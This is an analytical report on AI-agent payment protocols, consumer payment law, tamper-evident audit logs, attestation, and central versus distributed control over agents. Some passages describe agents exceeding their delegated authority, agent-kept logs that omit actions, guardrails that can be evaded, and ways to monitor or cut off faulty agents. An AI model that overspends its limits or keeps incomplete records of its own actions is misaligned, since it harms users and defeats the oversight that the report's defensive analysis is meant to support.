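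The evidence is more useful for some complaints than others. If the merchant sent different sneakers, its signed checkout shows what it promised. If the credential provider released $210 under a $200 limit, the records show its mistake. The records are much less help to a customer who wanted a men's size 9 but approved a mandate for the women's size, because the agent stayed within the limits. If the customer denies approving anything and the agent provider signed the mandates, the evidence comes mainly from a company that may share the blame.

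The investigator also has to obtain the records. The bank may hold the payment mandate, which contains a hash of the checkout but not the list of items. To see the list, the bank may need the checkout mandate from the merchant or the shopping agent, either of which could be on the other side of the dispute. AP2 does not cover how mandates are stored or retrieved, although its designers would like an automated way to request a checkout mandate. Aviv and colleagues add that a mandate can name the marketplace but not the seller that set the price or fees.

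AP2 provides evidence for deciding who bears the loss, but card networks will make that decision. Most networks may not yet receive the evidence they need. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, was still developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to find out what the consumer had authorized an agent to do.

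## How competing payment systems treat human approval

AP2 lets a user approve either a finished cart or a set of limits. Other agent payment systems mostly fix the type of approval in their design, and one needs no person once the agent's wallet has money in it. Companies have launched the first three systems in the table, and the fourth is a draft from the card industry.

| System | What a person's approval covers | Who can reverse a payment |
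|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | One purchase | The merchant, or the bank after a card dispute |
| x402 | Funding a wallet, unless the buyer's software adds limits | Nobody, though the seller can send the money back |
| Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines | A plan and a spending limit | Sellers have a settlement guarantee, and the launch material sets out no refund process |
| EMVCo's Intent Services (draft) | Whatever the consumer authorized, mainly standing limits | The same parties as for any card payment |

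### One purchase at a time

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. It ran Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, as Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) reported. When a buyer checks out, the agent's side sends the card details and an allowance to the merchant's payment processor, which returns a token that the merchant can charge. In Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the allowance limits the token to one checkout with one merchant, and sets a maximum amount and an expiry time.

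Stripe, as quoted by sysdesign-wiki, describes an ACP checkout as including "a human confirmation step". The payment token is poor evidence that this step took place, because a request for one must include at least one fraud score but has no field for proof that the buyer confirmed anything. The specification also lists "one_time" as the only allowance reason "currently" supported, so a later version could add standing permissions without a redesign.

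The merchant remains the merchant of record, the business that makes the sale and is responsible for it. Refunds work as they do for any other payment, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, and the agent can revoke a token before the merchant uses it. A buyer who paid by card can also complain to the bank that issued the card.

### A funded wallet

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase built x402 around 402, an old but rarely used web status code that means "Payment Required". When an agent requests something from a website, such as a weather forecast, the site replies with code 402 and a list of acceptable payments. The agent's software picks one, signs it with the key to its wallet and repeats the request. Cloudflare explains that a company called a facilitator then checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain, without holding the money.

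None of these steps involves a person, though somebody has to put money in the wallet. At $0.001 per request, a $5 deposit would pay for 5,000 requests. Base's developer guide *Call a paid service* shows how to cap spending per request and per session, but those caps are part of the buyer's software, so the seller can't tell whether they exist. A newer option lets the agent sign for a maximum instead of an exact price. In *Sign once, settle many times with x402*, Verges gives the example of authorizing $1 once and then making 100 one-cent payments.

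According to x402's *FAQ*, an exact payment is irreversible. A buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send a new payment back, although future versions might hold money in escrow. Shopify customers similarly can't open disputes on orders paid in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, according to Spark's *Dispute Resolution Without Chargebacks*. Being unable to reverse a payment hardly matters for a forecast that costs a tenth of a cent, but it would matter for a $200 pair of shoes.

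### Budgets for machines, and a shared record of them

In June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, which handles payments as small as a fraction of a cent. In one of Mastercard's examples, a coffee shop asks an agent to build its website. The agent finds suppliers of images, text, a domain name and hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated budget. The owner approves the plan and sets a spending limit, and a program on a blockchain records the limit. The agent then pays each supplier without asking again.

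The owner makes one real decision here, after seeing the plan and the price, which is more than x402 requires. Mastercard also guarantees that suppliers get paid, but the coffee shop would still need a way to recover its money if the agent bought unusable photographs.

A spending limit works only if someone keeps a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the agent has already spent $260 at three shops, a $60 purchase at a fourth would break the limit, but the fourth shop has no record of the earlier spending, and the card is still valid.

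On 1 September, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework that addresses this problem through Intent Services. Companies involved in a payment could register what the consumer authorized, look it up before or during a purchase, and update it afterwards. A bank could then see that only $40 was left. The framework would record a person's approval but not require it. Public comments closed on 30 September, and nobody has to adopt the framework yet. EMVCo may also develop a marker to show that an agent took part in a payment.

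### Who wants fewer interruptions

An agent's maker has a reason to avoid approval screens if it earns a fee on each sale, as Meta plans to. Merchants also lose some customers at every extra step, but they have a reason to want approval. Card network rules generally leave them with the loss from a fraudulent online purchase unless the bank authenticated the cardholder. Card-issuing banks want evidence for the same disputes. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that the industry considers a way to convey the customer's intent paramount for preventing widespread chargebacks, in which a bank takes a disputed payment back from the merchant.

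Payment systems therefore face more pressure to produce evidence than to obtain approval. In November, a bank may accept a signed record that the customer set a $300 limit in March, even if the customer has forgotten about it.

It is less clear who pays when the agent breaks the limit. On 17 September 2026, Mastercard introduced a virtual card that an agent can use without checking with the cardholder before each purchase. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, asked the company who would be responsible for an incorrect, fraudulent or unauthorized purchase. Mastercard pointed to Verifiable Intent, its record of the cardholder's instructions, and said that cardholders would have the same protections as for other card purchases. It did not specify who would bear the loss if an agent exceeded those instructions.

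Several groups of companies formed in 2026 to agree on common rules. In August, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reported that about two dozen firms, including Visa, Mastercard and the stablecoin company Rain, had formed the Agentic Payments Alliance to standardize authorization and other kinds of risk management. A month later, Ant International announced a "know your agent" framework with the two card networks, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026).

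Phil Bruno, the chief strategy officer of the payment software company ACI Worldwide, told Sataua that the card companies' race was "a land grab for infrastructure standards" and that the winners could keep the business for decades. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) instead predicts that merchants will support a stack of protocols, with no single winner. If so, a human-approval rule in any one protocol would be easier to avoid, because an agent could pay through another.

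### What consumers tell surveys

Consumers are more willing to let AI agents search for products than pay for them. PYMNTS found that 56% would let agents search for and compare products, while 37% would let them authorize payments. In a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers commissioned by ACI Worldwide, only 7% said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying on their behalf at all. The features they valued most were price-drop alerts and comparisons between retailers, each chosen by 35%.

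The gap between 37% and 7% is probably largely due to differences between the questions. "Authorize payments" could include an agent that pays after its user has agreed, but ACI's question ruled that out. People also often enjoy choosing fashion items, so the answers might be quite different for dog food or printer ink. And ACI sells payment software to merchants, who might buy more of it if they worry about customers' trust.

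People also tend to change their habits as they get used to a product. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones. Shoppers may be slower to do the same, because programmers can undo most of what a coding agent does. Still, a survey of people who have mostly never used a shopping agent is weak evidence of what they will accept in 2028.

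### American law on consent given in advance

In the US, an order can bind a customer who never saw it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. Whether the customer can recover the money then depends largely on payment law.

Regulation E sets the federal rules for debit cards and bank transfers. A transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days normally loses no more than $50. But under the official commentary, a consumer who willingly gives a card or password to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person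 no longer has permission.

Under that reading, someone who gave an agent their debit card with instructions to spend up to $200 could owe all of a $2,000 purchase. But the rule refers to a "person", and an AI agent isn't one in law, so a court would have to decide whether the agent's actions count as the consumer's own, those of the company that runs it, or something else. If the bank itself had recorded the $200 limit, that would probably help the consumer, since the bank could hardly argue that it thought $2,000 was allowed.

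Regulation E also has rules for payments authorized in advance that recur at "substantially regular intervals". They require a signed or similarly authenticated authorization and let the consumer stop a payment by giving three business days' notice. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to order dog food when it runs low and to spend no more than $80 a month. Those purchases may not be regular enough to qualify, so the customer may not have the right to stop payment under these rules.

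Credit card law protects customers more. It caps liability for unauthorized use at $50 and lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. But use counts as authorized if the agent appeared to have authority, and a valid token would suggest that it did. Payments from a cryptocurrency wallet have the least certain protection. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to interpret the law behind Regulation E as covering some of these payments, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

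### European law on the same question

The EU's second Payment Services Directive normally requires banks to apply strong customer authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment. This means checking two independent factors, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. For an online payment, the resulting code has to match a specific amount and payee. This works well for ACP but poorly for an open mandate, because the agent may not yet have found the shop or the price when the user approves.

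Banks can skip this check for online payments of up to €30, until the payments since the last check exceed €100 in total or five in number. A customer can also authenticate once to let a merchant collect later payments, as with a subscription. That works if the agent always buys from the same shop, but an agent that chooses among twenty shops would need a separate permission for each.

European law gives customers some protection when their advance consent is vague. If a customer lets a merchant collect a payment without specifying the exact amount, and the merchant takes more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund. A bank that doesn't require strong authentication generally bears the loss from an unauthorized payment, unless the customer acted fraudulently. European banks therefore have a financial reason to keep asking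 customers to authenticate payments, even if an agent protocol allows them not to. In November 2025, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a replacement for the directive that sets these rules. The technical standards that follow it would be a natural place to define what an agent's user can approve in advance.

The rival view looks strong on this point, because differences in law could mean that a customer in Ohio has to pay and one in Lyon gets a refund under the same open mandate.

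### Whether approval is disappearing

One prediction is that people will approve each purchase at first, then only general limits, and finally nothing. Some products have moved that way. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a system in which users must review every agent request in Link, the company's digital wallet, but Stripe planned to let them set spending limits and choose when agents could act alone. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* offers that choice, letting users approve either each purchase or a budget. Mastercard's September card also allows agents to buy without approval for each purchase, though cardholders can still require it before checkout.

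Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Meta's Muse reached millions of people with users approving the total of every purchase, as Stripe confirms. This evidently did not stop them from buying. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates OpenAI's removal of Instant Checkout to 4 March 2026. TechRound reports that OpenAI had found that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not complete purchases there. Most merchants with ChatGPT apps now seem to send customers to their own websites to pay (Forrester's *Agentic Payments In B2C Commerce*), which gives the person more to do. ACP survived the closure, and Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained* notes a new version in April.

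x402 doesn't follow this sequence either, because it never had an approval step to remove. So far, the amount of human involvement seems to depend more on the kind of purchase than on the date. Software buys data for a fraction of a cent without human approval, while people still confirm most purchases of goods such as shoes and televisions. Sales figures can't test the prediction, because they don't separate purchases that a person confirmed from those an agent made under a spending limit. If the prediction is right, the share made under a limit should rise among purchases of the same size. An overall rise caused only by more tiny payments wouldn't support it.

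### Whether limits protect people better than clicks

Supporters of limits reply that losing the approval screen may do no harm, because software enforces a limit every time, while a person who has already approved forty purchases may not read the next one.

A simple calculation shows when they are right. Suppose something has gone wrong with an agent, and it keeps trying to buy useless items at *p* dollars each. A user who sees every purchase notices a bad one with probability *c*, and then shuts the agent down. The expected loss before that happens is

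p × (1 − c) / c

A user with a spending limit of *L* dollars and no approval screen loses up to *L*. The two are equal when

c = p / (p + L)

With $40 items and a $200 limit, the break-even point is 40 / 240, or one in six. A user who notices fewer than one in six bad purchases is better off with the limit, and a more attentive user is better off approving each purchase. With a $1,000 limit, the break-even point falls to about one in 26, so even a careless user would do better on average by approving each purchase.

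Tight limits therefore protect people well, and people can combine them with approval. Subscription Insider's other example is an instruction to renew software subscriptions unless the price rises by more than 10%, which lets the agent handle routine renewals and leaves unusual ones to the person. But someone has to set the limits, and a user who wouldn't read forty approval screens may not change a default limit either.

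## How records of agent actions are made, kept and checked

When a spending limit replaces the approval screen, a person can catch a bad purchase only afterwards, by reading records of what the agent did. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that they can't cancel. To claim a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents went wrong.

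An audit trail can show whether agents did what the user authorized only if it links the user's instruction, the authority they granted, each agent's actions, and the result. Ordinary logs typically record that a payment went through but don't connect it to the instruction or the authority.

### Joining the records

Kühlewind, of Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, first published the IETF draft *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* in May 2026 and revised it in September. Under their proposal, each participant would log its own part of a task, using four types of record.

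| Record | What it captures | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals and refusals | The user asks for a cheap flight |
| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another | The user's agent lets the agency's agent buy an economy ticket |
| Authorization transition | Changes in permissions over time | The user's permission expires that evening |
| Action | What happened where the action took effect | The airline issues a business-class ticket |

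Every record has a trace ID, shared by all records of the same errand, and a parent ID, which identifies the event that led to the recorded one. An auditor gathers all the records with the same trace ID and follows the parent IDs back from the ticket to the user's request. The authorization transitions, read in time order, show what each agent was allowed to do at any moment.

If the agency's agent was authorized to buy only an economy ticket but the airline recorded a request for business class, that agent is at fault. If none of the grants of authority mentioned ticket class, every agent may have stayed within its authority, and only the interaction record would show that the user wanted something else.

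The records go to an audit store, which should be independent of the agents, because an agent's account of its own behavior can't settle a dispute with an outsider. The September revision also lets each agent keep its own store and send its records to the agents it deals with, which is simpler but, as Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge, requires more trust in the agents' operators. They also admit that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

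The May version included a separate work item to standardize how an agent asks a person for approval and records the answer or a timeout. The revision still includes plans for records of approvals and refusals but drops that item. That is a pity, because a standard record of timeouts would show which actions went ahead when nobody answered.

None of this is binding yet. With support from Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session to form a working group, but the IETF declined on 6 July. A working group has adopted the authentication draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which requires tamper-evident audit records. But as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the draft's minimum fields leave out the details that determine an action's effect. A log with only those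 fields would show that an agent had sent an email, but not to whom.

### Hash chains

A log is tamper-evident if later changes to it leave a trace. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before it. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of record *n* is

h_n = H(h_{n−1}, n, r_n)

where r_n is the record's content. If someone alters record 40, its hash no longer matches the value stored in record 41. If someone deletes it, the numbering has a gap.

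A person with full control of a hash-chained log can alter a record and then recompute every later hash. To make that detectable, the operator has to give the latest hash to an outsider from time to time. Otherwise, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, everyone still has to trust the operator.

Public logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree to make checking faster. An outsider can confirm that a particular record is in a log of a billion by computing about 30 hashes, since 2^30 is roughly a billion. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts a defense in which independent witnesses sign each version before anyone relies on it.

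### Certificate Transparency

The web has used public logs like this for more than a decade. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created a false certificate for Google's sites. Someone then used the certificate to spy on people in Iran. Browsers accepted certificates from any approved issuer, and Google had no reliable way to find out which ones had been issued in its name. Google engineers Ben Laurie and Adam Langley responded with Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published as an experimental specification in 2013. Issuers submit certificates to public logs, and website owners can search the logs for any they didn't request.

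Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, created a certificate for google.com without permission, and Google found it in the logs in September 2015. Symantec blamed internal testing and at first reported 23 improper test certificates, but further checks found more than 2,600. In 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper certificates in the logs, and by late 2018 Chrome had stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old system.

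Symantec had logged the google.com certificate because Chrome already required logging for one premium class of certificates. Chrome extended the rule to all new certificates in 2018, and Apple introduced a similar one that year. A certificate now needs signed receipts from approved logs, or the browser shows a warning instead of the website. Issuers therefore can't avoid the logs without making their certificates useless to most customers.

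A payment network could copy this by rejecting any agent's payment that lacked a receipt from a log. Letting the public read the entries would be harder, though, because shopping records, unlike certificates, are not public documents.

### What a valid log can leave out

Browser enforcement also deals with omissions, because browsers reject certificates that aren't logged. A hash chain can't do this by itself, and an agent's email arrives whether or not it is logged. Zhao constructs a case in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, while the company's mail gateway delivered four. In a preprint that Zhao cites, researchers injected 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

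Zhao therefore recommends having a second system, such as a mail gateway or an authorization server, also record each kind of consequential action. For purchases, the merchant's signed receipt could serve as the second record.

Having a second system write records also makes claims about human approval easier to test. In another part of Zhao's example, a company states that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows a click on "confirm" for one of these emails, but the authorization server's complete log has no matching grant. The company's policy requires such a grant, so this one email disproves the claim. To support the claim, an auditor would have to find a matching grant for every email the gateway delivered.

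### TRACE and hardware evidence

Remote attestation lets an auditor check which software was running. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, compute a hash of its code as it loads, and sign the hash with a key that the program's operator can't access. An outsider then compares the hash with one computed from the published code.

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a common format for such evidence about AI agents. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that OPAQUE, which sells software for this kind of protected computing, had contributed TRACE to the foundation. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop the format. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which is as hard to interpret as MCP's download counts.

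The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* identifies the agent, the AI model and the type of processor. It also includes a hash of the policy in force, the number of tool calls, a hash of their transcript and a link to a public registry. With records like this, an auditor could detect that a company had changed the model or loosened the policy after an inspection.

A TRACE record shows less than OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, claims when he says that TRACE makes it possible to prove what agents "actually did" (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). Someone still has to produce the transcript behind the hash, and the sample record has no field for the user's instruction or a person's approval. A policy that let an agent spend $10,000 without asking would produce just as valid a record as a stricter policy. If the AI model runs on another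 company's servers, attesting the agent's own machine doesn't show which model answered.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a related system that produces signed evidence that a guardrail has run. A guardrail is a program that screens what an agent receives and sends. The system detected every simulated change to the guardrail's code, the signed evidence or the agent's reply. But one of the guardrails caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer could study its public code to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such evidence as proof of safety. The protected version was about a third slower and needed a server that cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one.

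*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting behavior instead, by checking an agent's observed actions against constraints derived from its authorized job. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it depends on well-written constraints.

### Too many actions to read

Even a complete and public log is useful only if someone looks at it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina created 12 certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service. Cloudflare monitors certificate logs for its customers, but it learned of these certificates only when outsiders reported them in September 2025. It said its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses and had been too noisy for staff to rely on.

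Agents could produce far more records than one person could check. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking a day's actions would take about 83 hours. The company would need more than ten full-time reviewers.

It could instead check a random 1%, which takes 50 minutes. If 20 of the 10,000 actions are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about

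1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

and the reviewer still has to recognize it. For a 95% chance, the sample would have to include about 1,400 actions, or nearly 12 hours of work.

Random sampling works better against a persistent fault. If the agents take 20 bad actions every day, the chance of sampling at least one within ten days is about 87%. By then they will have taken 200 bad actions, which may be tolerable if they are overpaying for printer ink but not if they are leaking medical records.

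A reviewer is much more likely to find a bad action in the same 50 minutes if software first picks out suspicious ones. Suppose the software selects 500 actions because they are large, hard to reverse or involve an unfamiliar payee, and these include 15 of the 20 bad ones. A reviewer who checks 100 of the 500 at random has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one bad action. But anyone who learns the criteria can try to avoid them, so some checks should still be drawn at random from all actions.

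An AI reviewer can read all 10,000 actions, but its false alarms create work for people. The guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested missed 46% of unsafe content and wrongly flagged 11% of safe content. At those rates, it would catch about 11 of the 20 bad actions and flag about 1,100 good ones, and a person would need more than nine hours to check them all. That guardrail was designed to screen conversations, so a reviewer built for purchases could do much better. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of good actions, the checking would take about an hour.

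Somebody then has to check the AI reviewer. One method is to plant known bad actions and count how many it flags, much as Zhao suggests testing audit methods with seeded violations. People can also sample the actions it passed, but if they check 300 and find nothing wrong, the true share of bad actions could still be as high as 1%, or about 90 in 9,000.

Both tests work less well if the reviewer and the agents use the same AI model, because a deceptive product description that fools one may also fool the other. A company can reduce this risk by using a different model for the review. It can also make a named employee answerable for running the tests, which is a more realistic job than answering for 10,000 actions a day.

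### Who keeps the logs and who can demand them

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An amendment in July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems with certain uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers and the organizations that use these systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. National authorities can demand access to the logs if they give reasons.

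Most shopping agents probably won't count as high-risk under the Act. Even for systems that do, the Act generally doesn't require the log to name whoever approved an action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified the results. Legislators evidently can require logs to name the people responsible when they consider the stakes high enough.

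Technical standards will supply much of the detail. According to Zhao, an international standard for AI logging had reached its final draft by September, and a European one was awaiting approval. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained log format intended to meet the Act's requirements, but it is an individual's draft with no official standing.

Keeping logs for six months could be too short for agents that spend money. European bank customers generally have up to 13 months to report an unauthorized payment, so an agent's log could be gone before the customer complains. If a purchase relied on an approval from the previous year, the record of that approval could also be gone, unless someone kept it for as long as the agent could use the approval.

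Access to the records may be a bigger problem for consumers than retention. In the flight example, three companies hold most of the evidence, and each has a reason to withhold anything that suggests it was at fault. Kühlewind and Birkholz plan an optional way for authorized auditors to search the records, but don't settle who can authorize an auditor. EU data protection law lets the user request their personal data, which may not include the messages between the agency and the airline. A court could order the companies to hand over the rest, but a lawsuit may well cost more than the ticket. Card networks could help by requiring companies to release these records if they want to contest a refund.

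The main objection to detailed logs is that they record people's lives. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, although the users had no part in the dispute. An agent's log could be more revealing than a chat because it would also show what the person bought and whom they contacted. Trace IDs create the same tracking risk as agent identifiers.

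Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service where possible, and registering only a hash of a conversation in a public log. *aiAuthZ* describes a way to erase the sensitive contents of old records without breaking the hash chain. An auditor could then still prove that the agent had requested a booking and that the system had allowed it, but the record would no longer show that the user had wanted a cheap flight.

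## Central and distributed points of control over agents

Records can show that an agent is doing harm, but someone still has to stop it. The agent's principal can revoke its authority if they notice the problem and want it to end. Otherwise, whoever runs a control point has to act. A control point is a registry, trust list, network or other component whose operator can admit, refuse or cut off agents.

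### One order past five control points

Suppose a restaurant's agent orders salmon through a supplier's website and pays by card. Five kinds of operator could refuse it along the way.

| Control point | Effect of a refusal | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar or name registry | The supplier can't look up the public keys of the agent's operator | Send unsigned requests |
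| Certificate issuer | Software that checks certificates rejects the agent's identity | Try another issuer |
| Traffic filter, such as Cloudflare | The request never reaches the supplier's website | Visit sites with a different filter or none |
| List of trusted agent providers | Merchants and wallets reject mandates that the agent's provider signed | Pay with a credential the user holds |
| Card network or bank | The payment fails | Pay another way, such as from a cryptocurrency wallet |

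PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) points out that the merchant, the card issuer and the network must all recognize an agent before it can buy anything, so any of them can block the purchase at the payment stage.

None of these refusals shuts down the software, but the company that runs the agent, its hosting company or the supplier of its AI model could. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, however, doesn't depend on a hosting company or a model supplier.

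A refusal can also shut out people who did nothing wrong. If a million customers share one agent provider, a merchant that blocks the provider because of one bad agent turns all of them away. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes a partial remedy. Amazon plans to replace the single signing key for its agent browsing service with a separate key for each business customer, so a website could block one customer's agents and admit the rest.

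### Speed against power

Suppose a faulty agent cheats a different shop out of $200 every minute. A card network that blocked it after ten minutes would limit the losses to about $2,000. If 1,000 shops each had to discover the problem for themselves, they could lose $200,000 in total. But if the network blocked an honest agent by mistake, it would shut the agent out of all 1,000 shops at once, while a mistaken block by one shop would have little effect on the agent's user.

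The network's owner could also use this power against a competitor or an unpopular customer. In December 2010, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, although no court had ordered them to. A distributed design makes such exclusion harder, but it may leave nobody able to halt a dangerous agent.

Supporters of "decentralization" can mean that many people write a system's rules, that many run the service, or that no single party can revoke access. A system can be decentralized in only some of these ways. For example, anyone can help draft an IETF standard for signing agents' requests, while one company decides which signatures its filter accepts.

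### DigiNotar and email

DigiNotar, the Dutch issuer whose false Google certificate helped someone spy on people in Iran, discovered in July 2011 that intruders had broken into its systems. It revoked the false certificates it found, but missed the Google one and didn't warn the public. An Iranian user reported the problem in late August. Within days, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla removed DigiNotar from their browsers' lists of trusted issuers, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September.

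The removal worked because the browser makers didn't need DigiNotar's cooperation. Revocation by DigiNotar alone was much weaker, because browsers generally accepted a certificate if they couldn't reach the issuer's revocation service, and a spy who controls the network can block that check. The removal also harmed honest customers. DigiNotar had issued certificates for Dutch government websites, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request. Agent payments need a similar way to remove a provider without its cooperation, because a provider that signs false mandates is unlikely to report itself.

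Email shows how control can become concentrated even when the protocol is open. Anyone can run a mail server, and nobody can expel a person from email altogether. But Gmail had 1.5 billion users by 2018, so a sender that Google rejects loses much of its audience. In February 2024, Google began requiring anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate those messages, make unsubscribing easy and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Carlos Fenollosa, an engineer, wrote in 2022 that he had given up running his own mail server after 23 years because the large providers kept rejecting or hiding his messages.

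Spam is much of the reason email is concentrated among a few large providers. Every provider has to refuse bad senders, and a company that handles billions of messages can recognize them more easily than a small one. Websites will have to refuse bad agents too, so a few companies that filter agents could come to dominate agent traffic even if every agent protocol is open.

### Decentralized identifiers

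A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that its holder can create without a central registrar. The World Wide Web Consortium made the format a standard in 2022. Each DID includes a "method", which software uses to find a document containing the holder's public keys. A supplier that receives a signed order looks up the document and uses the key to check the signature. The Agent Network Protocol identifies agents by DID and, as Kang and Diponegoro explain, routes messages between them without a central registry.

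Whether the holder can revoke a key or identifier depends on the method. Under did:web, the document sits on the holder's website. The holder can replace a stolen key by editing the document, but the domain registrar or hosting company can take it offline. Under did:key, the identifier is an encoded public key, so nobody can take it away, but the holder can't cancel it if a thief copies the private key. Some other methods record changes on a blockchain, which lets the holder replace a key or deactivate the identifier without relying on a web host.

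The power to revoke belongs to whoever holds the controlling key under the blockchain methods, and to whoever can edit the file under did:web. If only the agent can make changes, the principal may be unable to revoke anything. The restaurant's owner would do better to keep control of the document and give the agent a separate signing key, which the owner can later remove. A supplier that the agent has cheated can only refuse to deal with the agent's current DID, and the agent can create another for almost nothing.

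The social network Bluesky uses DIDs for tens of millions of accounts. Nearly all of them use a method that depends on one directory, which Bluesky set up and ran. The company also holds the controlling keys for most users. The directory's operator can't forge a change without a valid key, but it could refuse to record a legitimate change. In 2025 Bluesky announced plans to move the directory to an independent Swiss organization. There is no comparable count of AI agents that use DIDs, partly because nobody has to register a did:key identifier.

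### ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. One registry gives each agent an identity and points to a file describing its services, and another collects client reviews. The third would record independent checks of an agent's work, but Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, reports that it has gone back for rework.

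Each identity is a token that its owner can sell, along with the reputation attached to it. The agent signs with a separate wallet, which the owner links to the identity. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* explains that a sale automatically clears this link, so the previous operator can't keep signing as the agent.

| Person | What they can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the identity | Unlink the agent's wallet or change its description | The identity, its history and the money in the wallet |
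| Client who wrote a review | Revoke the review | The review, marked as revoked |
| Someone the agent has cheated | Post a bad review | The identity and the wallet |

Anyone who checks the registry can see that the wallet has been unlinked, but the wallet still works. An agent that still has its key can keep paying sellers who don't check. Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, may be able to stop those payments because it can freeze USDC at any address. It did so in August 2022 for addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a service under US sanctions. USDC is the default currency for x402 payments, so an agent in this supposedly decentralized system may still depend on one company.

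The registry itself may also have a central owner. Mantlescan, which displays the registry's code on one network, shows that it is a proxy, a contract that passes requests to a second, replaceable program. Whoever can replace that program could in principle add a way to delete agents. *ERC-8004 in production* objects that a single registry owner controls agent identity for a whole network. Its own system has a separate registry for each collection of agents, but one owner still decides which registries the directory includes.

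Most of the registered agents don't appear to do anything. On the three busiest networks, 173,473 agents had registered by 13 May 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 3% to 15% of them, depending on the network, had a valid description and at least one declared service, or about 12,000 agents (7%) in total. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 networks in August. The two totals can't be used to measure growth, because the August count is lower than the May count on two of the networks even though identities are permanent.

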